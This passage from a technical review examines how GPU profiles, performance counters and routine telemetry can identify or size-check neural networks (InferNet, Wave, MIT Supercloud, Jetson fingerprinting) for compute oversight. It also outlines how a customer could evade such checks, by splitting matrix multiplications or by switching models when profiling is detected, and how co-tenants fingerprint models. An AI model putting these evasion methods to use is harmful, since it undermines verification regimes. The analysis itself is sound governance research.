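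Time-slice measurements are less useful to an operator because they require a second program on the customer's GPU, and a customer who has rented the whole GPU wouldn't expect to share it. The operator could run its own program there, but this would slow the customer's job. Developers who train large models rent many whole servers at a time, so co-tenant attacks are of little use for the jobs that matter most to regulators. None of the language models in these experiments had more than 14 billion parameters.

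The results are more encouraging for recognising small, known models. Both *PAGE404* and *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* identified models from coarse patterns, such as a burst of activity at start-up or the rhythm of training, without separating individual layers. An operator's routine readings also cover start-up, but differ mainly in being less frequent. Each language model recording in *PAGE404* has about 120,000 measurements over 48 seconds, while an operator who takes one reading per second would have 48. Neither study tested whether so few readings are enough to tell the models apart.

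## InferNet: recognising a known model from a summary of its kernels

The co-tenants in the previous attacks recognised models from delays and bursts of activity, without a record of what ran on the GPU. An observer who can run a profiler gets that record, and a short summary of it can be enough to identify a model. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) showed this for 36 image networks. Anwar and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, extended the method to 90 models and renamed it InferNet.

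### What the profile contains

InferNet uses nvprof's aggregate mode, which keeps totals but not the order of the kernels. For each kernel name, the profile gives the number of calls, their total time, and their average, shortest and longest times. It has similar entries for copies between main memory and the GPU, and for CUDA calls, which are requests a program makes to NVIDIA's software to reserve memory or launch a kernel. It also includes clock speeds, temperature, power and fan speed.

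These are two entries from a profile of the language model RoBERTa:

| Kernel | Calls | Average | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn` | 720 | 236 µs | 81 µs | 440 µs |
| `volta_sgemm_128x128_tn` | 240 | 361 µs | 262 µs | 490 µs |

The profile covers ten runs of a version with about 355 million parameters and 24 layers. Each run therefore made 72 calls to one kernel and 24 to the other, or three and one per layer. This fits the design of RoBERTa, whose layers each multiply by four weight matrices. An observer who knew the number of runs could infer that the network has 24 layers, or possibly 12 layers with twice as many multiplications in each. Anwar and colleagues only match profiles to names and don't try to count layers.

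The time spent copying data to the GPU is a rough clue to model size, because most of that data should be weights. Copying took 286 ms for RoBERTa and 3.9 ms for GoogLeNet, an image classifier with about 6 million parameters. Multiplying GoogLeNet's parameter count by the ratio of these times gives about 440 million parameters for RoBERTa, which is 25% too high. Two models on one GPU are weak evidence, but an observer could calibrate this estimate with more models. The copies hardly matter for identifying a model, since six of the seven classifiers lost at most one percentage point of accuracy when memory operations were left out.

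### Why different models use different kernels

NVIDIA's libraries contain many versions of the same operation and select one based on the layer's type and dimensions. GoogLeNet and InceptionV3 belong to the same family, but GoogLeNet spends 32% of its GPU time on a kernel that computes convolutions with the Winograd method, while InceptionV3 spends 39% on one that uses Fourier transforms.

*Tensor Core Performance*, an NVIDIA guide by Sarge and Andersch, explains how matrix dimensions affect speed, using an imaginary GPU with 16 processors and tiles of 10 × 10 numbers. An output of 40 × 40 needs 16 tiles, one for each processor. An output of 40 × 31 also needs 16 tiles, though some are nearly empty, so it takes about as long. An output of 40 × 50 needs 20 tiles, so four wait for a second round, in which 12 processors are idle. The library can reduce this waste by switching to a kernel with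 a different tile size. A small change in a layer's dimensions may therefore have no effect on the profile or change both the kernel and its duration.

A model's fingerprint comes from the combination of kernel names, counts and times, because the same kernel can run multiplications of different sizes. In the RoBERTa profile by Anwar and colleagues, one kernel handled three multiplications per layer, and its longest call took more than five times as long as its shortest. Their statement that each combination of layer type and size maps to a specific kernel is therefore too strong if it means that every size has its own kernel. AMD's *Performance report column reference* also warns that the same kernel name can stand for different computations.

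### How to read a kernel name

Kernel names can contain technical details. NVIDIA's *CUTLASS Profiler*, part of the documentation for an open library of matrix kernels, explains names such as this one:

`cutlass3x_sm90_tensorop_gemm_f16_f16_f32_f16_f32_128x128x64_2x1x1_0_ntn_align8`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cutlass3x` | Generated with version 3 of the CUTLASS library |
| `sm90` | Written for the Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100 |
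| `tensorop` | Uses Tensor Cores, the GPU's special units for matrix arithmetic |
| `gemm` | General matrix multiplication |
| `f16_f16_f32_f16_f32` | Two 16-bit input matrices, running sums in 32 bits, an optional 16-bit matrix to add, and a 32-bit output |
| `128x128x64` | Tile size along M, N and K |
| `2x1x1` | Thread blocks work in groups of two |
| `0` | Number of pipeline stages set automatically |
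| `ntn` | Whether each matrix is stored by column or by row |
| `align8` | Alignment of the input data in memory |

The number format is especially useful for estimating model size, because a memory reading doesn't reveal it. A kernel name that lists a 4-bit input would be strong evidence that the weights take half a byte each.

The kernel name gives the size of the tiles but not of the matrices. In the forum question *What does "sliced1x4_nn" mean in matmul?*, a developer multiplies a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix by a 3,072 × 64 matrix. The profiler shows the kernel `volta_sgemm_64x32_sliced1x4_nn` and a grid, or arrangement of thread blocks, of 1 × 96. One tile of 64 and 96 tiles of 32 give an output of 64 × 3,072, which is the correct size with the dimensions swapped. If each block computes one tile, a profiler that records the grid can therefore reveal two of the three dimensions to within a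 tile, but InferNet's totals leave out the grid.

Kernel names aren't always reliable evidence. InferNet recorded kernels labelled "volta" on a Tesla T4, which belongs to the later Turing generation. Some newer NVIDIA kernels have names that start with "nvjet", which developers in the forum thread *What is this kernel 'nvjet_tst_112x64_64x9_1x2_h_bz_bias_TNN'?* find hard to interpret. One reply suggests that the names were meant for people with access to the source code.

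Customers who write their own kernels can also name them as they like. In *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels*, maknee discusses a case in which adding "cutlass" to a kernel's name made it faster by 100 to 150 trillion operations per second. Developers therefore sometimes have a reason to put "cutlass" in the names of kernels that don't come from the CUTLASS library.

### Which parts of the profile identify the model

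Anwar and colleagues recorded 20 profiles of each model on each of two GPUs, a Tesla T4 in Google Colab and a Quadro RTX 8000 on a local server. Each profile covers ten runs of the model, each on a single input of zeros. In the main test, they trained seven standard classifiers on three quarters of the profiles and tested them on the rest.

| Information given to the classifier | Number of features | Best accuracy |
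|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 849 | 100% |
| Kernels only | 447 | 100% |
| CUDA calls only | 375 | 100% |
| Clock speeds, temperature, power and fan speed only | 27 | 61.3% |
| Only whether certain kernels and events occurred | 68 | 57.4% |

The system readings are the closest to what an operator already collects. The classifier that used them was 61.3% accurate, far above the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 models, but Anwar and colleagues warn that these readings may reflect the conditions of a particular run. The classifier also scored 100% on its training data, so it had partly memorised the examples.

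Three features were enough for nearly 100% accuracy. Two were the total and average time of the `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn` kernel, and the third was the total time of a kernel that adds up partial results. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also needed only three features, but theirs came from kernels for comparing numbers, batch normalisation and convolution. The most useful kernels therefore depend on the list of models and the software, so hiding a few kernels would probably not protect a model.

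### What the 100% covers

The main test used 60 PyTorch models, 56 for images and four for language. The full list of 90 also includes 24 image networks and six language models in TensorFlow. Nearly all of the TensorFlow image networks are also on the PyTorch list, so there are fewer than 70 distinct designs. The six TensorFlow language models include GPT-2, BERT and Gemma, but the detailed results don't include a test on them.

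The 100% result is also weak evidence that the method works under changing conditions, because repeated runs of a model were almost identical. For five of the seven classifiers, one training profile per model worked as well as 20. Adding a model to the list is therefore quick, since a profile takes 45 to 120 seconds to record.

The four language models in the main test are two sizes each of RoBERTa and XLM-R, both from 2019. The largest has about 560 million parameters, less than a fiftieth the size of Qwen2.5-32B. All four process a whole text in one pass instead of generating an answer token by token, so the test did not cover the decode phase, which is much of the work on today's language model servers.

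A live server would also produce less regular profiles. The number of tokens processed together changes constantly, and the library may switch kernels as that number changes. Total times and call counts depend on how many requests the server has handled, which an operator may not know. Average times and the ratios between call counts would be more useful, but two of the three best features in the main test were total times.

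Anwar and colleagues ran every model on a single GPU. If a customer splits a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix over eight GPUs, each GPU multiplies by a 4,096 × 512 matrix, and the library may select a different kernel for that size. The GPUs also run extra kernels to exchange results. An observer might therefore need a separate profile for each way of splitting a model.

### Modified and pruned models

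To see whether classifiers could recognise adapted versions of public models, Anwar and colleagues trained them on image networks with 1,000 output classes and tested them on versions with ten. With the 25 best features, five of the seven classifiers still scored 100%. But the change affects only the end of the network. In ResNet-18, it removes about 4% of the weights and leaves all the other layers the same size. The experiment doesn't show how well the classifiers work when a developer adds or widens layers.

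They also tested pruned networks, with half of the weights set to zero, and two classifiers again scored 100%. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues expected this result in their own version of the test, because PyTorch doesn't skip the zeros. The GPU runs the same kernels on matrices of the same size, so the profile hardly changes.

Anwar and colleagues' conclusion that InferNet works on extensively optimised models is broader than either test supports. Quantisation changes the number format and therefore the kernels, and fusion removes some kernels. An observer could add profiles of quantised and fused versions to the list, but this would make it several times longer.

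### Transfer to other GPUs and frameworks

Accuracy fell when the training profiles came from a different GPU or framework. The table shows the results for naive Bayes, the most accurate of the seven classifiers in all four tests.

| Training profiles | Test profiles | Correct model | Correct family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadro RTX 8000 | Tesla T4 | 71.4% | 96.7% |
| Tesla T4 | Quadro RTX 8000 | 74.6% | 96.3% |
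| PyTorch | TensorFlow | 58.2% | 80.0% |
| TensorFlow | PyTorch | 64.1% | 78.3% |

An attacker would probably do worse than this if the training and test profiles came from different GPUs. An attacker with only one GPU might well choose the random forest classifier, in which many decision trees vote on the answer, because it was the most accurate when both sets of profiles came from the same GPU. Across GPUs, it identified the correct model only 42.5% and 45.3% of the time.

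Both GPUs belong to the Turing generation, and Anwar and colleagues argue that InferNet doesn't depend on the particular GPU within a generation. CloudRift's *Surfacing a 60% performance bug in cuBLAS* gives reason to doubt this. When the company ran the same batch of small 32-bit matrix multiplications on an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and an H200, NVIDIA's library used a different kernel on each, even though the first two are from the same generation. Applying InferNet to another manufacturer's GPUs would be harder still, since AMD's kernels have entirely different names.

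An operator can largely avoid this problem by profiling the listed models on every type of GPU it owns. It can handle differences between frameworks similarly, by profiling the models in each framework. When Anwar and colleagues trained on profiles from both PyTorch and TensorFlow, random forest again scored 100%. The operator would still have to update the profiles when customers move to new software versions.

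### A model that is not on the list

InferNet always outputs a name from its list of known models, and its handling of missing data makes that name even less meaningful for an unfamiliar model. If a profile lacks a kernel that the classifier has features for, InferNet fills in that kernel's average values from the whole dataset and marks it as absent. If a profile contains a kernel that no listed model uses, the classifier has no feature for it.

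A new 16-bit language model might run mostly kernels that aren't in the dataset, leaving the classifier with little except averages and absence marks. A simple check for unfamiliar kernel names could catch many such cases, but neither version of the study tests one. The check would miss a new design that runs familiar kernels in different proportions. For such a model, counting layers from the number of kernel calls may be more informative than the classifier's answer.

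### When an operator would have a profile

The two versions of the study assume different levels of access. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues assume an attacker with administrator rights, for example because the sealed program runs on the attacker's own machine. Anwar and colleagues assume an ordinary account on a platform that doesn't restrict profiling. In both versions, the attacker starts the program under the profiler and chooses its input. An operator who rents out GPUs may have administrator rights, but the customer usually starts the program and chooses its input.

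Most profilers also record only when someone turns them on. OpenXLA's *GPU Kernel Stats Tool* covers only kernels launched during a profiling session. Some products, such as the commercial profiler Zymtrace, are designed to collect profiles from running systems. Zymtrace links each kernel to the code that launched it and sends the results to a central server. An operator would have to install such a tool on the customer's machines or persuade the customer to do so.

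*Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025), by McDougall, Davies of NVIDIA and colleagues, describes collecting kernel types and times from GPUs in real use as a significant challenge for chip manufacturers. If even manufacturers find this difficult, cloud operators probably don't routinely keep such profiles for every customer.

Recording kernel names and times should slow a job much less than reading performance counters. But Anwar and colleagues don't report how much nvprof slowed their models, so their results don't show how much continuous profiling would slow a busy server.

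O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also tested a more revealing source, PyTorch's built-in profiler, which records the settings of each layer. Their software used these records to reconstruct the code of all 36 image networks without a list of candidate models. The attack requires someone to replace the program's copy of PyTorch with one that has the profiler turned on. An operator that supplies customers with a ready-made PyTorch installation could technically do this, but it would be altering the customer's software instead of just monitoring the hardware.

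## Wave: checking a claimed model size with performance counters

InferNet can only name models that are on its list. Some kinds of oversight don't require a name, only a check that a model is at least as large, or at most as large, as its developer claims. Haoxuan Xu, Chen Gong and colleagues built Wave to do this check with performance counters, and described it in a paper for ASPLOS 2026, a computer architecture conference. The experiments are in a public code repository, *Wave*, under the account sept-usc. The account is named after a security lab at the University of Southern California led by Mengyuan Li, the paper's senior author.

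A minimum size matters when users pay for a large model, since a company could save money by serving a smaller one. The repository calls this the cloud inference scenario. A maximum size would matter if a rule limited how large a model a customer may run.

### From counters to a parameter count

Wave collects its data with Nsight Compute, which normally requires administrator rights. Many performance counters describe how efficiently a kernel runs. NVIDIA's profiler guide, for example, explains how to count the cycles in which a processor could have issued an instruction but didn't. The numbers of arithmetic operations and bytes loaded depend more directly on the model. In an introductory experiment on an RTX 5080, a consumer GPU, the researchers recorded how the number of operations in matrix multiplications changed with the width and number of layers of a Llama model. Another experiment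 compared the number of bytes a model loaded to compute queries, keys and values with the theoretical number.

The theoretical number is easy to derive for a standard transformer of width *d*, in which every query head has its own key and value head. The GPU multiplies each token's list of *d* numbers by three *d* × *d* matrices, one each for queries, keys and values. At two bytes per weight, the two counts are:

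bytes of weights loaded = 3 × d² × 2 = 6d²

operations = 3 × d² × 2 × tokens = 6d² × tokens

The second formula has a factor of 2 because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. If the counters show 100.7 MB loaded, dividing 100.7 million by 6 and taking the square root gives a *d* of 4,096. If they also show 402.7 million operations, dividing operations by bytes gives four tokens. The operation count alone would be equally consistent with one token in a model of width 8,192.

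The attention step has one more *d* × *d* matrix for its output, and the standard feed-forward part has two matrices of *d* × 4*d*. This brings the total to 12*d*² parameters per layer. If the kernel sequence repeats 32 times, the layers have 12 × 4,096² × 32 parameters, or about 6.4 billion. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back would each add 131 million.

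Checking a model's size is easier than copying its design, because some errors about the design don't change the size. A model with 8 layers of width 8,192 and one with 128 layers of width 2,048 both have 6.4 billion parameters in their layers. An overseer who mistook one for the other would still get the size right.

Wave passes its measurements to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The repository's scoring rules imply that the solver looks for a model that fits the measurements but contradicts the claim. For instance, if a customer claims at least 6 billion parameters, the solver looks for a smaller model that could have produced the same counts, and the claim fails if it finds one.

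Unclear measurements therefore count against the customer. If the counts fit both a 5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model, a customer honestly running the larger one fails the check. Requiring a closer match between model and measurements would reduce these false alarms, but it could exclude the model actually running and let a false claim pass.

### Caching and batch size

Both the bytes loaded and the parameter count grow with *d*², so a percentage error in the bytes causes the same percentage error in the estimated parameter count. In a standard model with 32 layers, each byte that the query, key and value step loads corresponds to 64 parameters. The table shows how the estimate for the example model changes in four situations.

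| Situation | Bytes counted | Implied width | Implied size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few tokens, all weights read from GPU memory | 100.7 MB | 4,096 | 6.4 billion |
| 50 MB of the weights already in the cache | 50.7 MB | 2,906 | 3.2 billion |
| 2,048 tokens, with their activations included in the count | 117.4 MB | 4,424 | 7.5 billion |
| 512 tokens, with each weight counted four times | 402.7 MB | 8,192 | 25.8 billion |

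The second row assumes that the counter covers only reads from GPU memory and misses data already in the GPU's L2 cache. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) lists an L2 cache of 50 MB for the H100 and 128 MiB for the newer GB300. The GB300's cache could hold all 100.7 MB, but a model this large would rarely find a layer's weights still there, because the GPU reads almost 13 GB of other weights between two uses of the same layer. The counter is likely to miss more in small models, since much of the network may stay in the cache. By default, Nsight Compute clears the caches before it measures each kernel, which should remove most of the effect.

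The activations in the third row take up 8,192 bytes per token. They are negligible for a few tokens but add 17% for a 2,048-token prompt.

The fourth row applies to a counter that records loads into the GPU's processors instead of reads from its memory. If the GPU divides the output into tiles 128 tokens high, 512 tokens need four rows of tiles, and the processors load all the weights once for each row. The figure leaves out the activations, which the processors also load repeatedly. An observer therefore has to know where on the chip each counter measures traffic.

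Operation counts have a similar weakness. The GPU's matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, so they may process padding along with the real tokens. The counters could then record as many operations for four tokens as for 16 or more, and dividing operations by bytes would overstate the batch size.

### Shared heads and wider layers

Many current models save memory by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. This makes the key and value matrices smaller, so the 6*d*² formula underestimates the width. The table applies the formula to three models, using the dimensions that Wang and colleagues list.

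| Model | Query heads and key/value heads | Query, key and value weights | True width | Width from 6d² | Size from 12d² per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 and 8 | 50.3 MB | 4,096 | 2,896 | 3.2 billion |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 and 4 | 33.0 MB | 3,584 | 2,346 | 1.8 billion |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40 and 8 | 73.4 MB | 5,120 | 3,498 | 9.4 billion |

An observer who knows the ratio *r* of key/value heads to query heads can use a corrected formula:

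bytes of weights loaded = 2d² × (1 + 2r)

For Llama-3-8B, *r* is 1/4 and the formula becomes 3*d*², which gives the correct width of 4,096. An observer who doesn't know *r* can use the matrix at the end of the attention step, which is *d* × *d* in all three models regardless of how many heads share keys and values.

Even the correct width doesn't always give the correct size. For Qwen2.5-32B, 12*d*² parameters in each of 64 layers add up to only 20 billion, because the model's feed-forward part is much wider than the standard one that the formula assumes. A reliable check therefore has to measure the feed-forward kernels too.

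A simpler approach would add up the bytes that all kernels load while the model generates one token. A dense model reads almost every weight once per pass, so 12.9 GB would mean 6.4 billion parameters at 16 bits, regardless of how the heads and layers are arranged. This would work even for a megakernel. But the total also includes the KV cache, and in a mixture-of-experts model it covers only the experts in use. Counts for individual kernels let the observer separate weights from cache, because only the attention step reads the cache.

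### Claims 25% too low and 25% too high

Wave's minimum-size tests cover several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100. Each run generates two tokens, one from prefill and one from decode, and the check uses the decode step. This is a favourable case, because the GPU loads the weights for very few tokens and activations hardly affect the count. The RTX 5080 has 16 GB of memory, so a 16-bit model held entirely on that card can't exceed 8 billion parameters.

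The researchers set the claimed size 25% below or 25% above the true one, for minimums and maximums.

| Claim | Is it true? | Correct result | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of the true size | Yes | Solver finds no model that breaks the claim | False positive |
| At least 125% of the true size | No | Solver finds one | False negative |
| At most 75% of the true size | No | Solver finds one | False negative |
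| At most 125% of the true size | Yes | Solver finds no model that breaks the claim | False positive |

Accepting a true claim takes more precision than rejecting a false one. The solver can reject a false claim by finding one model that contradicts it, and the model actually running is enough. To accept a true claim, it must rule out every model more than 25% smaller or larger than the real one. In the 4,096-wide example, if the number of layers is known, the byte count must narrow the possibilities to between 75.5 MB and 125.8 MB. The extra activations from a 2,048-token prompt would not push the estimate outside this range, but ignoring shared heads would.

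These margins also limit what a pass would show. The tests don't cover the case of a developer who is 10% over a legal limit.

### Rearranged computation

A customer who wants to stay under a size limit has a reason to make the model look smaller. One way is to split a large matrix multiplication into several smaller ones, which gives the same answer. Each kernel then loads fewer weights, and an observer who mistakes one kernel for the whole multiplication will infer a narrower model. The total number of weights doesn't change, so the observer can recover the size by working out which kernels belong to the same multiplication.

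Wave's tests of a maximum include models disguised this way. The data covers 14 cases: one unmodified model, three with all the linear layers split, and ten with between one and five layers split at random. The models have a width of 1,024 and a feed-forward width of 4,096, and process four texts of one token each. A standard layer of this size has 12.6 million parameters, so even 32 of them would total only about 400 million. Larger models would use different kernels and tile sizes, and the tests don't show whether the solver would group those correctly.

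Customers also split models over several GPUs for ordinary reasons. If the example model ran on eight GPUs, an observer who measured only one of them and applied the 6*d*² formula would get a width of 1,448.

A customer who has to meet a minimum could make a small model look larger by having it do extra work that doesn't affect its answers. The repository describes no test of this. It includes the recorded counters and the scripts for scoring them, but its description doesn't give error rates for either bound or the number of split models Wave detected.

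### The cost of reading every kernel

Rahman and Tajdari cite Wave as the source of their figure of 1,200 to 5,300% overhead and say it reads 24 counters per kernel. They also write that Wave tells families of inference workloads apart with 87 to 93% accuracy, but every verification test in the repository gives a yes-or-no answer about size. Their reference also gives the paper a different title from the one on Li's publication list. The 87 to 93% figure is therefore not good evidence of how accurately Wave checks a size claim, and the overhead figure is second-hand.

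A slowdown of this order is plausible for Nsight Compute, though. A GPU can record only a limited number of counters at once, so the profiler runs a kernel several times, collects different counters each time, and restores memory between runs.

The example model has 12.9 GB of weights at 16 bits. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.13 TB per second, so reading the weights takes at least 4.1 milliseconds per token. With Rahman and Tajdari's overhead, a token would take between 54 and 222 milliseconds, which no commercial service could accept for all its traffic.

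The repository measures profiling overhead when collecting a single timing measurement and when collecting Wave's full set of counters. Comparing the two shows how much of the overhead comes from the profiler itself and how much from the number of counters. If most of it comes from the counters, a check that used only operations and bytes could have much lower overhead.

### Sampling a few passes

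Continuous measurement may be unnecessary, because a model's size doesn't change from one token to the next. Wave's own tests of a minimum use a single decode step. An operator could profile an occasional pass and leave the rest alone:

average overhead = share of passes profiled × overhead of a profiled pass

At the upper overhead figure of 5,300%, profiling one pass in 1,000 would add 5.3% to the running time, and profiling one in 10,000 would add about 0.5%. A user whose request was profiled would wait a fraction of a second longer.

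Sampling can miss a customer who uses a different model only some of the time. If a share *f* of passes uses the other model, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one of them is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one pass in ten uses the other model, 22 samples give a 90% chance of catching it. If one in a hundred does, the operator needs 230 samples for the same chance, which would take just under four hours at one per minute. This assumes that the check is correct on every sampled pass. Given enough samples, even a low false-positive rate would raise an alarm about an honest customer.

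The calculation also assumes that the customer can't predict when a sample will be taken. Nsight Compute normally has to launch the program it will measure, so the customer would know about the profiler in advance. The customer's software could also detect the slowdown from profiling and switch models for later passes. Sampling single passes at random would limit the benefit of switching, but a longer measurement would give the customer time to react.

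Models that run on several GPUs are harder to sample. Some of their kernels wait for data from another GPU and may never finish if the profiler repeats them on only one GPU. The operator would have to coordinate the measurement across all the GPUs or skip the communication kernels.

Sampling therefore answers most of the objection about overhead, but not the objections about cooperation and evasion. New hardware could address some of these. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes ShadowScope+, a version of its monitoring system built into the GPU. Small units in each processor collect counter readings as kernels run, and another unit compares them with stored readings from a trusted run. The paper reports a minimal effect on speed because this happens alongside the kernels. Most of the remaining overhead comes from moving the readings across the chip. In the paper's tests, the monitoring system also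 detected attacks that made a network skip a layer.

ShadowScope+ checks whether a known program runs as expected, so it would need a different comparison to check the size of an unknown model. It would also need new chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya looks for a system that rival states could add to existing hardware to build confidence in an agreement on AI. Wave fits this aim better because today's GPUs already have the counters it needs. But under such an agreement, the data centre's owner is the party being checked and controls all the software on the machine. Rahman and Tajdari argue that readings from such an owner are reliable only if the hardware prevents tampering, which would also apply to Wave's counters.

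## MIT Supercloud: naming the architecture from routine monitoring data

Wave needs performance counters, which make a customer's job run many times slower. At the MIT Supercloud, a computing centre for researchers, a team tried to identify neural network architectures using only the status readings that the centre already collected. Like a cloud operator, the centre runs the machines and can monitor every job without the user's help.

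### Readings from every GPU job

The GPU part of the system has 224 servers, each with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs. According to *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), when a job starts, the scheduler, which assigns jobs to servers, also starts nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for GPU status. The tool takes a reading from each of the job's GPUs every 100 milliseconds until the job ends. The readings don't include job numbers, so the researchers had to add them afterwards. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (2024), a study of power limits at the same centre, uses such readings from 123,204 GPU jobs.

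*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* uses seven of the readings:

- GPU utilisation
- memory utilisation
- memory used
- memory free
- GPU temperature
- memory temperature
- power

These seven readings contain less information than seven independent ones would. Memory used and memory free add up to a nearly fixed total. Samsi and colleagues also found that jobs with high GPU utilisation tend to have high memory utilisation, power and temperatures, but that memory used was largely unrelated to these measures.

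### A list of 26 networks

To get jobs with known networks, the team ran 3,430 training jobs of its own, using public code and data.

| Data | Networks | Variants | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | U-Net | 9 | 1,431 |
| Images | VGG | 3 | 560 |
| Images | Inception | 2 | 484 |
| Images | ResNet | 6 | 464 |
| Text | BERT and DistilBERT | 2 | 361 |
| Graphs, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule | DimeNet, SchNet, PNA and NNConv | 4 | 131 |

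The classifier must pick one of the 26 variants (closed-set identification), so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. Variants within a family often differ only in size, as VGG-11 and VGG-19 do. A classifier that always recognised the family but then picked its most common variant would be right for only about 35% of the jobs. A score well above that therefore means the readings can also be used to distinguish networks of different sizes.

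The researchers cut a window of about 60 seconds from each GPU's recording. Each window contains 540 samples of the seven readings, or 3,780 numbers. They made separate datasets from the first minute of each recording, the middle minute, and minutes chosen at random. They used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing.

### The first minute and the middle minute

| Classifier and input | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
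|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 28 summary values | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest, compressed readings | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| LSTM, full readings | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Support vector machine, compressed readings | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |

The best score was about ten percentage points higher for the middle minute than for the first. The researchers suggest that jobs spend the first minute loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whatever the network. In *PAGE404*, by contrast, the start-up phase was the most useful for recognising language models. Those programs were loading trained models of different sizes, whereas a training job may start with little to load except its data.

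### Which readings carried the signal

Seven of the 28 summary values in the first row of the table measure how much each reading varies, and the other 21 measure how far each pair of readings varies together. The summary discards the order of the samples, so the 93.0% result did not depend on the rhythm of the training steps.

Another classifier, XGBoost, reached 88.5% on random minutes. Its most useful values included the variation in GPU utilisation and in power. The top value was the covariance of GPU utilisation with what the researchers list as CPU utilisation, though they probably meant memory utilisation, because their input had no CPU readings. The formula they give also doesn't subtract each recording's average, so the values may reflect how high the readings were as well as how much they varied.

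Utilisation and power may fluctuate differently for different networks because a small network finishes each batch quickly, leaving the GPU idle until the next one arrives. If so, the signal also depends on the batch size and how fast the server supplies data, and a customer could change both without changing the network.

Memory used was not among the top three, although it is the reading most directly related to model size. It usually stays flat in the middle of a training job, so there is little variation to measure.

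### Averages over the whole job

MIT invited other researchers to identify the jobs with 95% accuracy. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, reached that level by using the entire recording. They divided each recording into 100 or 1,000 equal windows and gave the classifier either the average or the standard deviation of each reading in each window. The best classifier scored at least 95% in every experiment, compared with 90% for a single extract from the middle. The real improvement may be smaller than five points, because the original study had already reached 93.0% using one minute from the middle.

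This result is encouraging for operators whose monitoring systems sample less often. In a one-hour job divided into 100 windows, each average covers 36 seconds, so the classifier doesn't need to track second-by-second changes. But each average would come from about 360 samples, so a single reading every 36 seconds would be much noisier.

The method also needs the complete recording, so it can only identify a network after the job has ended. Weiss and colleagues leave early identification to future work. An extract from the middle of the recording could give an answer sooner, and accuracy was about 90% whether the extract had 100 samples (ten seconds) or 1,000.

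### Recordings of one job in both training and test data

A fair test would avoid having jobs from the same user or project in both the training and test sets. The labelled jobs don't allow this, because the research team ran all of them. The results therefore can't show how well the classifier would recognise the same network in code written by someone else.

A more serious problem is that Weiss and colleagues split their recordings with a standard function that balances the classes but ignores which job a recording came from. They had 19,481 recordings from 3,430 jobs, an average of between five and six per job. When several GPUs train one network, each usually processes its own share of the batch at the same pace, so their readings should look alike.

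Suppose a job used six GPUs and one of its recordings is in the test set. The chance that at least one of the other five is in the training set is:

1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

For a job with two GPUs, the chance is 80%. The classifier could often succeed by matching a recording to one from another GPU in the same job, without learning anything general about the network. The original study counted recordings in the same way, and its researchers don't mention keeping recordings from the same job together. Accuracy on new jobs is therefore probably lower than 93% or 95%, but neither study shows by how much.

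### Differences from customers' jobs

The labelled jobs also differ from the centre's usual workload. According to Samsi and colleagues, 85% of users' GPU jobs ran on a single GPU, where median utilisation was only 23%. Half of the two-GPU jobs barely used their GPUs, perhaps because the users were still writing or debugging their programs. The median job lasted about four minutes. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that jobs longer than a day accounted for 70% of GPU-hours. Long jobs give an operator plenty of data and are the most likely to matter for oversight.

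The list of networks is old, as *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (2025) dates the recordings to between February and October 2021. The recordings include no inference, no mixture-of-experts models and no chatbot-style language models, so none of the 26 labels would fit one of today's large language models.

Changes at the centre can also make the recordings out of date. The Supercloud later introduced system-wide power limits, which cut off the highest power readings, and variation in power was one of the classifier's best signals. In November 2026, researchers were still using the 2021 recordings to forecast power demand, which suggests that newer public data of this kind is scarce.

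### Memory patterns on small devices

Memory use was the strongest signal in a study of NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and robots. In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022) assume that an attacker can run an ordinary program on the board. The attacker can then read memory use, CPU load and GPU load from the board's status tool without administrator rights. The researchers sampled these readings about every 1.6 milliseconds while the board loaded an image network and classified one image.

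The classifier recognised eight network families with 99% accuracy from eight seconds of data. It was almost as accurate using only memory use, while GPU load alone gave 94.2% and CPU load alone 89.2%.

Two features of this set-up help explain the difference from the Supercloud. The CPU and GPU on a Jetson board share the same memory, so one reading covers the whole program. The program also stops after a single image, so much of the recording probably shows the network loading. The researchers rescaled each memory curve to run from 0 to 1, so the classifier used the curve's shape, not its size in megabytes. Rescaling makes the method less dependent on what else is in memory but removes the information most useful for estimating model size.

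Patwari and colleagues also tested their classifier on variants missing from its training data. For example, they trained it on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 and tested it on ResNet-34 and ResNet-101. It chose the correct family in 87.2% of cases. This tests new designs better than the Supercloud studies do, although the classifier names only the family, and every variant came from a family in the training data.

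The memory signal was fragile. When an encryption program ran in the background, accuracy on known variants fell with the amount of data it processed:

| Data encrypted in the background | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
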